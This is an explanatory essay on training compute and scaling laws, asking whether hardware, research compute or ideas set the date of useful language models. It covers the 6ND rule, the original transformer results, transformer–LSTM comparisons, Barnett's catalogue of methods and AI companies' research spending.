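# Compute, scaling laws and the timing of large language models

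## Training compute and the question of timing

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers start with random values, run real text through the network, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually followed, and shift each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training on billions or trillions of tokens, the network can continue a story, answer a question or translate a sentence, since each of these tasks can be done by predicting what comes next.

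Large language models became widely useful between about 2018 and 2023. Computers had been getting faster for decades, but the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, dates only from 2017. If somebody had invented it in 2005, useful language models might have arrived years earlier, or the design might have gone unused until computers were fast enough. Deciding between these possibilities requires defining "compute" and "useful" carefully.

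### The cost of a training run

Researchers track training by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, and the reported loss is an average over many tokens. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1 in 20 has a loss of ln 20, about 3.0; at 1 in 10 the loss is about 2.3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that the loss fell smoothly as models, datasets and training runs grew. Losses are comparable only between models tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, and a lower loss does not by itself show which tasks a model can do.

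Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in one training run from start to end. For a transformer with N parameters and D tokens of training text, a short rule gives it closely enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, the forward pass performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 2N operations for a model with N parameters. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, because it must calculate how the error depends on both the parameters and the inputs of every layer. The total is about 6N operations per token.

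OpenAI's GPT-3 makes a good worked case. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it 175 billion parameters, and it trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15e23 FLOP

Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, used the same figure of 3e23 (a 3 followed by 23 zeros) in *AI Transformed*, an interview in The Batch. The rule leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. That computation grows with the length of text the model processes at once, but by Kaplan and colleagues' formula it adds less than 2 per cent for GPT-3.

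Models of very different sizes can take similar amounts of compute to train. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, lists Qwen3-1.7B at 3.7e23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3, though it has about a hundredth of the parameters; it trained on 36 trillion tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, N is the number of parameters used per token rather than the total. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took 1.3e24 FLOP. GPT-4 took about 2e25 FLOP by the usual outside estimate, some sixty times as much as GPT-3. The EU's AI Act uses a training compute threshold of 1e25 FLOP to pick out models for closer regulation, a use that *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) examines.

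### One run, all the runs, and the machines

The amount of compute a machine performs, measured in FLOP, is its speed in FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds it runs. GPT-3's training run would take ten years on a machine that sustains 1e15 FLOP/s and about five weeks on one that sustains 1e17.

Neither figure covers the work that came before the run. Cumulative compute is all the compute that a laboratory, or the whole field, has used up to some date, including for failed experiments. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data and basic research. This estimate covers one company in one year, well after the period in question, and the ratio may have been different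 in 2017. Still, it suggests that developing a training method can take far more compute than applying it. Epoch AI concludes that a competitor who learns what works could copy the result for a fraction of the cost.

Claims about timing sound alike and rest on different quantities:

- "Nobody could have trained GPT-3 in 2010" is a claim about hardware: the FLOP/s in existence, the share of it that one buyer could get, and the length of time they could keep it. The world's total stock of chips overstates what any one laboratory commands. Even now, Epoch AI thinks, most AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier models.
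- "Nobody could have invented the transformer in 2010" is a claim about cumulative compute, and especially about research compute, the part of it that goes on experiments. The size of the largest final run says little either way.
- "The transformer would have been no use in 2010" is a claim about the training compute of single runs. To test it, one has to compare the transformer with its rivals at the size of run that people could then afford.

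The three questions could have different answers. A computer big enough for the training run may exist for years before anyone does the experiments that would justify booking it.

### How LSTMs and transformers process text

The transformer's main rival was the LSTM, or long short-term memory, a recurrent network that led language modelling before 2017. An LSTM carries a state, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises the text so far. It reads one token at a time, combining each with the state to produce a prediction and a new state. Learned gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite. Information from token 5 can affect the prediction after token 500 only if the state retains it through 495 updates.

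The procedure is also slow on modern chips because the machine cannot start on word 500 of a text until it has finished word 499. It can work on many texts at once, which helps a good deal, but it must still process each text one word at a time.

A transformer doesn't use a running summary. For each token it computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted average of the corresponding values. This operation, called attention, lets word 500 draw on word 5 directly. The result goes through a further block of the network, and the process repeats in each layer. In training, the full text is available from the start, so the machine can process every position at once, with a mask that blocks each position from the tokens after it. GPT-3 has 96 layers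 and a window of 2,048 tokens, so processing a full window takes 96 layers in sequence, while a one-layer LSTM would take 2,048 steps.

Graphics processors, the chips that made this kind of training practical, contain thousands of arithmetic units and reach full speed only on large blocks of identical operations. Transformers provide such blocks as big matrix multiplications, while LSTMs provide smaller ones and leave the processor waiting between them. However, the work of attention in a transformer grows with the square of the text's length, and when a transformer is writing text rather than training on it, it has to go one token at a time, as an LSTM does.

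Parallel processing improves utilisation, the share of a chip's rated FLOP/s that a run achieves. Higher utilisation shortens a training run without changing its FLOP count. If transformers also learn more from each FLOP, that is a separate advantage. The distinction matters for counterfactual history because a computer that does one operation at a time gains little from a design that allows many at once.

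### Putting a number on an idea

To compare an idea with a bigger machine, researchers convert the idea into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old method's result. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, give the recipe: train with the new method on compute C, find the compute C′ at which the old method would do equally well, and divide C′ by C. For instance:

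- The old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 1e21 FLOP.
- The new method reaches the same loss with 2e20 FLOP, so its gain is 5.

Often nobody has trained the exact model needed for the comparison, so researchers can only set a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, outscored GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. Since GPT-3 had about 20 times the training compute, Davidson and colleagues put the gain above 20 on those tests. They do not claim that Toolformer was as good as GPT-3 overall, since a calculator helps with little besides arithmetic.

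The gain from a method may vary with the size of the training run, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute. A method that gives a factor of 5 at both 1e21 and 1e24 FLOP is scale-invariant. If the factor rises from 5 to 50 over that range, the method is scale-dependent, and anyone who tries it only in small runs will undervalue it.

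### Three senses of "usable"

A method can be called usable when it works at all, when it beats the alternative, or when it is worth paying for. It can meet these standards years apart.

GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, could answer questions without any training on question-answering, but it did not beat models trained specially for the task. Brown and colleagues report that it got 4 per cent on one standard set of questions, and that on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, it scored more than 35 points below the best system of 2020. GPT-3, after seeing a few examples in its prompt, scored 71.2 per cent on the trivia test TriviaQA, ahead of other groups' specially trained models that also could not look things up, but it still did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

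Whether a model is worth paying for depends on who is paying and what they expect to get. Shazeer put the cost of GPT-3's training run on the order of $1 million. The essayist Gwern called GPT-3 expensive by the usual standards of deep learning but cheap by those of government, military or commercial budgets. A university group and a defence ministry would therefore have given different dates for when large models became affordable.

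### Three answers

The best-known argument that compute was the limit is *The Bitter Lesson*, by the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019). Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation won by a large margin because computation kept getting exponentially cheaper. Researchers built their own knowledge of chess, Go or speech into their programs, which helped for a while and then stalled. Methods that relied on search and learning overtook these programs once machines were fast enough. But Sutton is writing about which methods win in the long run, and he allows that somebody still had to find a way to use the computation. His essay is therefore less decisive about timing than people often assume, and it doesn't rule out a useful transformer some years earlier.

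MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that hardware determined when large language models became possible. It calls the efficiency of hardware "the binding constraint" of the past 70 years, and estimates that training a current model on a 1946 computer would have cost many times the world's annual output. In its account, the ideas came well before the hardware. Claude Shannon described the statistical prediction of text in 1948, Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, an artificial neuron, in 1957, and several people found early versions of backpropagation, the method behind the backward pass, before it came into general use in the mid-1980s. The paper concedes that some key algorithms were missing, but argues that faster machines would have brought them sooner by showing which lines of research worked. It also cites Bernard Widrow and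 Michael Lehr, who wrote in 1990 that the speed of serial computers kept neural networks small. Their account is convincing evidence that hardware was the constraint in 1990, but much weaker evidence that it still was in 2005.

The opposite view, that the hardware was already sufficient and ideas were the limit, has few defenders in print. One is rahen, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who was replying to a claim by another commenter, adwn, that old hardware fell short by three orders of magnitude for even basic text understanding. Rahen answered that EXO Labs had run a 300,000-parameter language model on a Pentium II, a late-1990s processor, at about 50 tokens per second, and that useful language reasoning on a small scale had been possible decades ago. But training a model takes far more computation than running it. By the 6ND rule, training that model on a billion tokens at the speed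 rahen gives would take about two years, and GPT-3 is more than half a million times its size.

The blogger Dynomight has a better calculation. Training GPT-2 took very roughly 1e21 FLOP, which BlueGene/L, the fastest computer of 2005, could have done in 41 days at its full rated speed. But Dynomight does not conclude that only the idea was missing. Nobody in 2000 knew how to improve language models much, what a good one would cost, or how good it might be, so nobody had a reason to commit a supercomputer to training one. Cheaper compute allowed more experiments, promising results drew in people and money, and those produced more ideas. Dynomight thinks that if people in 2005 had known 1e21 FLOP was enough to train a useful text generator, they would have built one before 2018.

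That is close to the third answer, which is that the value of an idea depends on compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured the transformer's gain over an LSTM at 7.9 times for one level of loss and 29 times for a lower level, which takes more compute to reach. Their largest models had under 30 million parameters, so any figure for the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4 is an extrapolation. If the pattern holds, a shortage of compute delays an idea both by reducing its gain and by making researchers less likely to notice it. This position is closer to MIT FutureTech's than it looks (Alex Fogelson is an author of both the paper and the post). The answers differ on what an early discovery would have changed. If hardware was the limit, a transformer invented in 2005 would have changed nothing until the machines arrived. If ideas were the limit, it would have brought later developments forward by about a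 decade. If the value of the idea depended on compute, the discovery would have started to help once affordable runs were large enough to make the gain obvious, and finding that date requires measurement.

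## The compute used to invent the transformer and later methods

Inventing the transformer took very little compute by later standards. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) trained the models in *Attention Is All You Need* on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 graphics processors. The base model, with 65 million parameters, took 12 hours to train, and a larger version, with 213 million, took three and a half days. Training GPT-3 three years later took nearly 100,000 times as much compute as training the base model.

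Both models translated English sentences into German or French. Translation was a good way to test new designs because rival groups trained on the same public collections of sentence pairs and published comparable scores. The usual score, BLEU, ranges from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with one written by a person.

### The comparison with recurrent and convolutional models

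Vaswani and colleagues compared their models with the best published systems. These included recurrent networks, such as Google's translation system GNMT, and convolutional networks, which compute each word's representation from a window of neighbouring words. The comparison also included ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Each ensemble took eight times as much compute to train as the corresponding single model.

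| System | Type | English–German BLEU | English–German FLOP | English–French BLEU | English–French FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteNet | convolutional | 23.75 | – | – | – |
| Deep-Att | recurrent | – | – | 39.2 | 1.0e20 |
| GNMT | recurrent | 24.6 | 2.3e19 | 39.92 | 1.4e20 |
| ConvS2S | convolutional | 25.16 | 9.6e18 | 40.46 | 1.5e20 |
| MoE | recurrent, mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0e19 | 40.56 | 1.2e20 |
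| Deep-Att ensemble | recurrent | – | – | 40.4 | 8.0e20 |
| GNMT ensemble | recurrent | 26.30 | 1.8e20 | 41.16 | 1.1e21 |
| ConvS2S ensemble | convolutional | 26.36 | 7.7e19 | 41.29 | 1.2e21 |
| Transformer, base | attention only | 27.3 | 3.3e18 | 38.1 | 3.3e18 |
| Transformer, big | attention only | 28.4 | 2.3e19 | 41.8 | 2.3e19 |

On English–German translation, the base transformer outscored every competing model, including ensembles, with about a third of the training compute of the lowest-compute competitor. The big transformer scored another BLEU point higher, but it used as much compute as the single GNMT model and more than the other competing single models.

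English–French had eight times as many training sentences, and the base model lost to every rival. This doesn't show that transformers do badly on small budgets, since the rivals had used at least 30 times as much compute and nobody reported how they would have done with 3.3e18 FLOP. The big model won with about a fifth of the compute of the best single rival. (Vaswani and colleagues give its score as 41.8 in the table and 41.0 in the text. At 41.0 it would still beat every single model, but not the GNMT and ConvS2S ensembles.)

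Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, use these results to estimate the transformer's compute-equivalent gain at 20 to 50 times. For the lower figure, they compare the base model with a system that took 7.7e19 FLOP, which they describe as the best English–French rival, but that figure is for the English–German ConvS2S ensemble. The ratio of 23 is still correct for German. However, both ends of their range compare one transformer with an ensemble, and training eight models to average them takes a lot of compute for a one-point gain. Compared with the best rival single model, the gain is at least 6 times for German and at least 5 times for French.

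The FLOP figures estimate how much computation the processors could have done during training, which is more than they did. Vaswani and colleagues multiplied training time by the number of processors and by an estimate of each processor's speed, which was 9.5e12 FLOP/s for the P100. The base model trained on about 2.5 billion tokens in each language, so the 6ND rule gives about 1e18 FLOP, or roughly 30 per cent of the published figure. The rest was unused capacity. An LSTM that left its processors idle for longer would therefore have a higher figure for the same amount of arithmetic, so the transformer's advantage combines better learning per operation with higher utilisation. ConvS2S helps to separate the two, because a convolutional network also processes all the words of a training sentence at once. The base transformer beat it by two points with a third of the machine time, so parallel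 processing is probably not the whole explanation.

These results suggest that the transformer didn't need much compute to work for translation. Eight Nvidia K40s, a card released in 2013, would have supplied the base model's 3.3e18 FLOP in about 31 hours at the speed Vaswani and colleagues use for that card. A smaller transformer, with two layers instead of six and 36 million parameters, scored 23.7 on an earlier year's test sentences. On the same sentences, and with nearly the same training data, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017), in *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, typically got about 22 from recurrent models of around 66 million parameters. They kept their baseline deliberately simple, so better tuning would have closed some of the gap, but there is no sign that the transformer had to be large to work.

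The transformer didn't need a huge dataset either. Vaswani and colleagues also trained a four-layer transformer to work out the grammatical structure of sentences, using only 40,000 examples. It scored 91.3 out of 100, compared with 88.3 for an earlier recurrent network applied to the task in the same way, though a more specialised recurrent model reached 93.3.

The first runs also took more processor time than necessary. *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (2018) reports training a big transformer nearly five times as fast on one machine with eight processors by using lower-precision arithmetic, larger batches and higher learning rates.

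### Translation and general text generation

Those who believe in a high threshold can reply that translation is much easier than writing general text. The source sentence determines most of what the output must contain, so the model needs little knowledge of the world. A model that answers questions from memory has to store facts in its parameters, so it needs more of them and far more training text. Dynomight roughly estimates that training GPT-2 took 1e21 FLOP, about 300 times as much as the base transformer, and GPT-2 was still poor at answering questions.

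Translation also suited attention because sentences are short. For a text of n tokens and a model that represents each token with d numbers, Vaswani and colleagues gave the work of a self-attention layer as proportional to n²d, and that of a recurrent layer as proportional to nd². Attention therefore takes less compute when n is smaller than d, as it easily is for a 30-word sentence in the base model, where d is 512. For a document of 2,048 tokens, attention would take four times as much compute as recurrence, ignoring constant factors. Later models avoided this by using a much larger d, which itself takes compute. On the hardware of 2005, a small transformer would have been less practical for documents than for sentences.

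This is a good argument about the application but a weaker one about the method. If a useful general text generator needs 1e21 FLOP or more with any architecture, then the LSTM faced the same barrier. The argument about the transformer depends on whether LSTMs matched it at the compute budgets people then had. Sanderson and colleagues think LSTMs roughly did for general text. They cite earlier work in which LSTMs were more efficient at small scale, but transformers became more efficient as training compute grew. The translation results show only that this pattern doesn't hold for every task.

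An earlier transformer would also have been useful before bigger machines arrived. Translation was already a product, and companies were paying for the compute to improve it. If the transformer had translated better than other designs, researchers would have kept working on it, and somebody would probably have tried it on plain text.

### Barnett's catalogue of 36 methods

The transformer might have taken unusually little compute to discover, so it is useful to compare it with other methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. He selected methods because the developers had adopted them, rather than by citation count, and included those inherited from earlier models in the two families. Barnett wanted to know whether legal caps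 on compute would slow algorithmic progress, but his data are also relevant to when people could have made the discoveries.

For each method, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it and made two estimates. He calculated the FLOP for every model trained in the paper, including the variants trained only for comparison, and added them up. He also multiplied the number of processors by their speed to get the FLOP/s of the hardware. Some figures came from correspondence with the researchers, and others he could not recover. A few entries show the spread:

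| Method | Year | Purpose | FLOP | Hardware, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | splits text into tokens | 9.0e18 | 2.3e13 |
| Transformer | 2017 | architecture | 4.0e19 | 8.5e13 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | spreads a model's memory over many processors | negligible | 5.0e16 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | computes attention with less memory traffic | 6.2e20 | 2.5e15 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | divides compute between model size and data | 1.05e23 | unknown |
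| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9e23 | unknown |

Nine of the 36 methods took almost no FLOP to invent. Most of them perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not need to finish training a model to see whether it still learned. A few passes through the network were enough. But many of these methods spread work over a large cluster, so testing them required one.

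With those nine excluded, the FLOP used to develop a new method grew 2.53 times a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the FLOP/s of the hardware grew 2.14 times a year (1.44 to 2.76). Since FLOP/s per dollar improved only about 1.3 times a year, Barnett concludes that cheaper chips cannot explain all of the growth. Research teams also spent more. If the trends continue to 2028, the median method will take about 1e24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the Nvidia processor that many laboratories used in 2023 and 2024.

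These growth rates measure how much compute researchers used, which may be more than they needed, since a team with a large cluster will tend to run large experiments. Barnett finds that the FLOP used on a method rises with the FLOP/s of the hardware available, which could happen either because new ideas need more compute or because researchers use what they have. Some of the growth surely reflects a real need, because finding out how a method behaves at 1e23 FLOP takes close to that much compute. Multi-token prediction's developers used more compute than GPT-3's whole training run, but nobody has shown that they needed to.

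Barnett then asked how many of the methods a compute cap would still have allowed. Limiting each project to GPT-2's training compute would have allowed about half, as would limiting each to the speed of eight H100s. He thinks this calculation overstates the harm, because a team working under a cap would use compute more sparingly.

The figure of one half is less certain than it looks. In Barnett's table, about twenty methods fall within the FLOP limit, but nine of these used almost no FLOP, and five of the nine ran on more hardware than eight H100s provide. Only about a third of the catalogue meets both limits. Barnett also has hardware figures for only 23 of the methods and lacks them for several that used the most FLOP, so the true share within the hardware limit may be lower than half.

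Which methods the limits exclude matters more for timing than the exact share. The transformer falls well within both limits, as do byte-pair encoding, FlashAttention and AdamW, a widely used rule for updating a model's parameters. Many of the excluded methods are ways of dividing a model among hundreds or thousands of processors. Someone with only eight processors could not have tested these methods and would have had no use for them, so their value clearly depended on compute.

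### Failed runs, later tests and earlier work

Barnett counts only the experiments reported in the paper that introduced each method. He calls the totals a lower bound on the compute researchers used, but not on the compute they needed, since a more careful team might have managed with less. The totals may leave out many experiments. The transformer paper, for example, reports about twenty versions of the model, but its note on contributions credits Niki Parmar, one of the inventors, with evaluating "countless model variants", and nobody has published how much compute those took.

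Tests at larger scale come later, often from other groups. Fill-in-the-middle training, which teaches a model to complete a gap in a text, took 6.6e22 FLOP in the original paper. DeepSeek's later test took 8.6e22 FLOP, and Barnett lists it as a separate entry. He has no such follow-up for most methods. This matters a great deal for the transformer, because Vaswani and colleagues had no evidence that it would keep improving as compute grew by another four or five powers of ten.

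The catalogue also leaves out the research that a method builds on. Attention already existed when Vaswani and colleagues began, mostly as an addition to recurrent translation models. Britz and colleagues, at the same company, had just used more than 250,000 processor-hours to test variants of those models. Removing attention lowered the models' translation scores from about 22 to between 10 and 12. That project used around 3e21 FLOP, based on the processor speeds that Vaswani and colleagues assume. By the same method, all the translation runs reported in the transformer paper used roughly 1e20 FLOP, if compute rose in proportion to model size.

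One result from that project directly influenced the transformer's design. Attention needs a rule for measuring how well a query matches a key. The simplest is the dot product, which multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. Additive attention instead passes the query and key through a small network. Britz and colleagues found that the two rules did about equally well when the lists were short, but at a length of 1,024 the dot product's score fell to 18.2 while additive attention's stayed at 22.1.

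Vaswani and colleagues cite this finding and offer an explanation. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then their dot product has a variance equal to the length of the lists, dₖ. Long lists therefore produce large scores, and the softmax function, which turns the scores into weights, puts nearly all the weight on one token. Its gradients become tiny, so the model learns slowly. The cure was to divide by the square root of dₖ:

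Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values for all the tokens. The transformer uses a dₖ of 64, so it divides the scores by 8. The group chose to scale the dot product rather than switch to the additive rule because graphics processors run large matrix multiplications very efficiently.

It is hard to say how much of the 3e21 FLOP should count towards the transformer. Only a few of several hundred runs concerned this point, and the argument about variance can be worked out by hand, but somebody had to notice the problem first. Suppose that failed runs and earlier work came to a hundred times Barnett's figure. Discovering the transformer would then have taken about 4e21 FLOP, far more than its largest training run but only about an eightieth of GPT-3's. On these numbers, research compute could have limited the date of the invention, though the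 size of a single run did not, and neither the research nor the largest run required a computer able to train GPT-3.

### Spending on experiments at AI companies

Company accounts give better evidence on unpublished experiments, but only for recent years. The estimate that final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development compute in 2024 rests on leaked figures of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over an unstated number of years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which put research compute for 2024 at $2 billion, and added this to the training figure because nobody outside OpenAI knew how the company separated the two categories. OpenAI spent a further $1.8 billion on running models for users.

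The costs of the final runs are Epoch AI's own estimates. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per processor-hour. The low values together give about $130 million, and the high values about $1.2 billion. The figure of one tenth is therefore rough, but even the high estimate for that run is less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

Other companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) used stock-market filings from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final runs took 22.6 and 12.3 per cent of their research and development compute spending, respectively. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts training, research and internal use at about two thirds of Anthropic's compute bill for the first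 half of 2026, but the filing doesn't separate experiments from final runs.

Denain and Wu point out that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments use processors less efficiently than a long final run, because jobs fail and machines sit idle between them. If utilisation in experiments were half that of the final runs, OpenAI's final runs would still account for only about 18 per cent of the FLOP, compared with 10 per cent of the spending.

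These figures support the claim that a laboratory's cumulative compute matters more than its largest run, with two reservations. First, the remainder includes synthetic data and models that the companies never released, so it isn't all a search for new methods. Second, a company will spend heavily on experiments when a failed final run would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2017 a failed run of the base transformer wasted 12 hours on one machine, and a team could try again.

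If experiments mainly produce knowledge, companies that follow the leaders should need fewer of them. MiniMax's higher share of compute for final runs fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share does not, and Denain and Wu do not think three companies are enough to settle the question. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues that copying has not removed the need for experiments, and that many of the most notable innovations came from organisations with a lot of compute, such as Google and OpenAI. Barnett's table appears to support the second point, since 29 of his 36 methods came from industry. But rich companies also hire the most sought-after researchers, which makes the effect of their compute hard to isolate. Academic groups produced byte-pair encoding, AdamW and FlashAttention, and the results Google published for the transformer came from one machine.

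### Whether researchers can replace compute

The spending figures show how much compute companies chose to buy, but not how much of it they needed. If clever researchers can make up for missing experiments, a field with little compute and many good people could have found the transformer early. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near 0, the two are needed in nearly fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, so extra researchers achieve little without extra compute.

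Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems could speed up AI research without more hardware, which depends on the same quantity. Their method looks at how companies responded to prices:

ln(K / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

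K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. σ is high if companies buy much more compute per person when compute becomes cheaper relative to staff. The estimate from the data was 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then replaced raw research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by the training compute of the company's models. They did this because a researcher at a leading laboratory may need to test ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models keep growing. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a value of 0 would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements. The two estimates differ because the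 price of a FLOP fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

The data do not show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect the estimates, because the constant term would absorb the error, but a ratio that changed over the decade would distort both. The problem is worse for the version based on experiments. The assumption implies that every company could run the same number of frontier-sized experiments every year, and it puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Much of that version's very close fit is therefore automatic, and Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate could be badly wrong.

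The version based on raw compute has better data, but its result is also uncertain. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which moves it from the range for substitutes to just inside the range for complements. More than a year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) still treats experimental compute as only a possible bottleneck.

Taken at face value, an elasticity of 2.58 counts against the idea that cumulative compute set the pace of discovery, because more researchers could have made up for slower machines. An elasticity near 0 seems to support it, and MIT FutureTech's argument that faster machines would have brought the missing ideas sooner depends on a similarly low value. But the estimate near 0 comes from measuring compute by how many experiments it could run at the scale of the largest models of the day. In 2005 those models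 were tiny, and a modest computer could have run many such experiments. On this account, discovery slows because the largest models keep growing, not because total compute is low.

Small experiments may not predict what happens in large ones, and Whitfill and Wu include a factor for this. If a run at a thousandth of the frontier's size is as informative as a full-size run, the same budget allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. They hold the factor fixed, but it must be lower for methods whose benefits depend on scale. A 12-hour run was enough to show the transformer's lead in translation, but showing it on ordinary text may have required a much larger run.

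## LSTMs and transformers as training compute grows

In their study of scaling, Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same dataset of web text, with the same window of 1,024 tokens, and compared their loss in different parts of the window. LSTMs did as well as transformers of the same size on tokens near the start, but fell behind on later tokens.

The LSTM's fixed-length state probably explains this. Near the start of the text, the state can hold most of the relevant information, but by the 800th token it has had to discard much of it. The difference should matter more as models grow, because the loss fell more steeply from early tokens to late ones in larger models. Kaplan and colleagues took this as a sign that larger models recognise patterns more quickly. An LSTM that can't use distant text misses much of the improvement on later tokens.

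However, Kaplan and colleagues compared models with equal numbers of parameters, which do not always use equal compute. For example, they also trained Universal Transformers, which apply the same parameters several times. These did slightly better than ordinary transformers of the same size, but used more compute. A comparison at equal size also doesn't show how much extra compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer, and the timing of useful language models depends on that figure.

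### Measuring the gap in compute

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and two kinds of transformer at a range of small sizes, then compared the best loss each architecture reached for a given amount of training compute.

For the LSTM, they started from settings that Melis and colleagues published in 2017 for the best LSTMs of the time. They used one layer because a two-layer version did worse at every size. Their one important change was to turn off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it can't memorise a small dataset. LSTM users of the 2010s relied on dropout, but it did harm when web text was plentiful. Turning it off lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9.

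The "retro" transformer approximates the original design by undoing four of the modern transformer's refinements that became standard after 2017. It uses the older activation function, type and placement of normalisation (a rescaling step that keeps signals in a workable range), learning-rate schedule, and method of marking each token's position.

The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. Gundlach and colleagues trained them all on C4, a public collection of web pages, in 128-token sequences, with 40 tokens of text per parameter. A badly chosen learning rate could create a false gap between the architectures, so they tried eight rates at each of eleven sizes, separately for each architecture, and fitted a rule for setting the rate at any size.

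They then plotted loss against compute and kept the points with the lowest loss for their compute. No model can predict text perfectly, because several continuations are usually reasonable, so the loss has a floor. Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9 and fitted a power law to the part above it, the reducible loss R:

R = a × C^(−α)

Here C is training compute, α is the scaling exponent and a is a constant. The fits gave these values:

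| Architecture | Exponent α | Constant a | Fit (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 0.980 |
| Retro transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 0.998 |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 0.999 |

Ten times as much compute cuts the LSTM's reducible loss by 14 per cent and the modern transformer's by 19 per cent. The retro transformer is nearly as good as the modern one, needing only about a third more compute to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the change in exponent therefore came from the transformer itself rather than from later refinements.

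The modern transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM was 7.9 times at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29 times at 2.5. With the floor added back, these are losses of 5.3 and 4.4, at which a model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 200 and 1 in 80. Extrapolated to the compute of leading models in 2017, the gain is about 77 times. (The first version of the paper gave 6.3 and 26 times for the two loss levels, and commentators still quote its figures.)

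These results rest on a narrow range of compute. The fits use only points above 1e16 FLOP, and the largest LSTM took about 1e17 by the 6ND rule. The LSTM's exponent therefore comes from roughly one power of ten. On the fitted line, an LSTM needs about 8e17 FLOP to reach a reducible loss of 2.5, which is more than the largest LSTM used, so even the 29-fold gain seems to involve some extrapolation.

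The models are also so much smaller than GPT-3 that the vocabulary table takes up most of the largest LSTM. The table stores 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens, which uses 19.3 million of the model's 20.5 million parameters and leaves about 1.2 million for the recurrent network itself. By the same arithmetic, the largest transformer has about 16 million parameters outside its vocabulary table. Most of the LSTM's computation therefore goes to choosing among tokens rather than keeping track of the text. Adding a second layer gave worse results at these sizes, but the best shape for an LSTM of 20 million parameters may not be the best for one of 2 billion.

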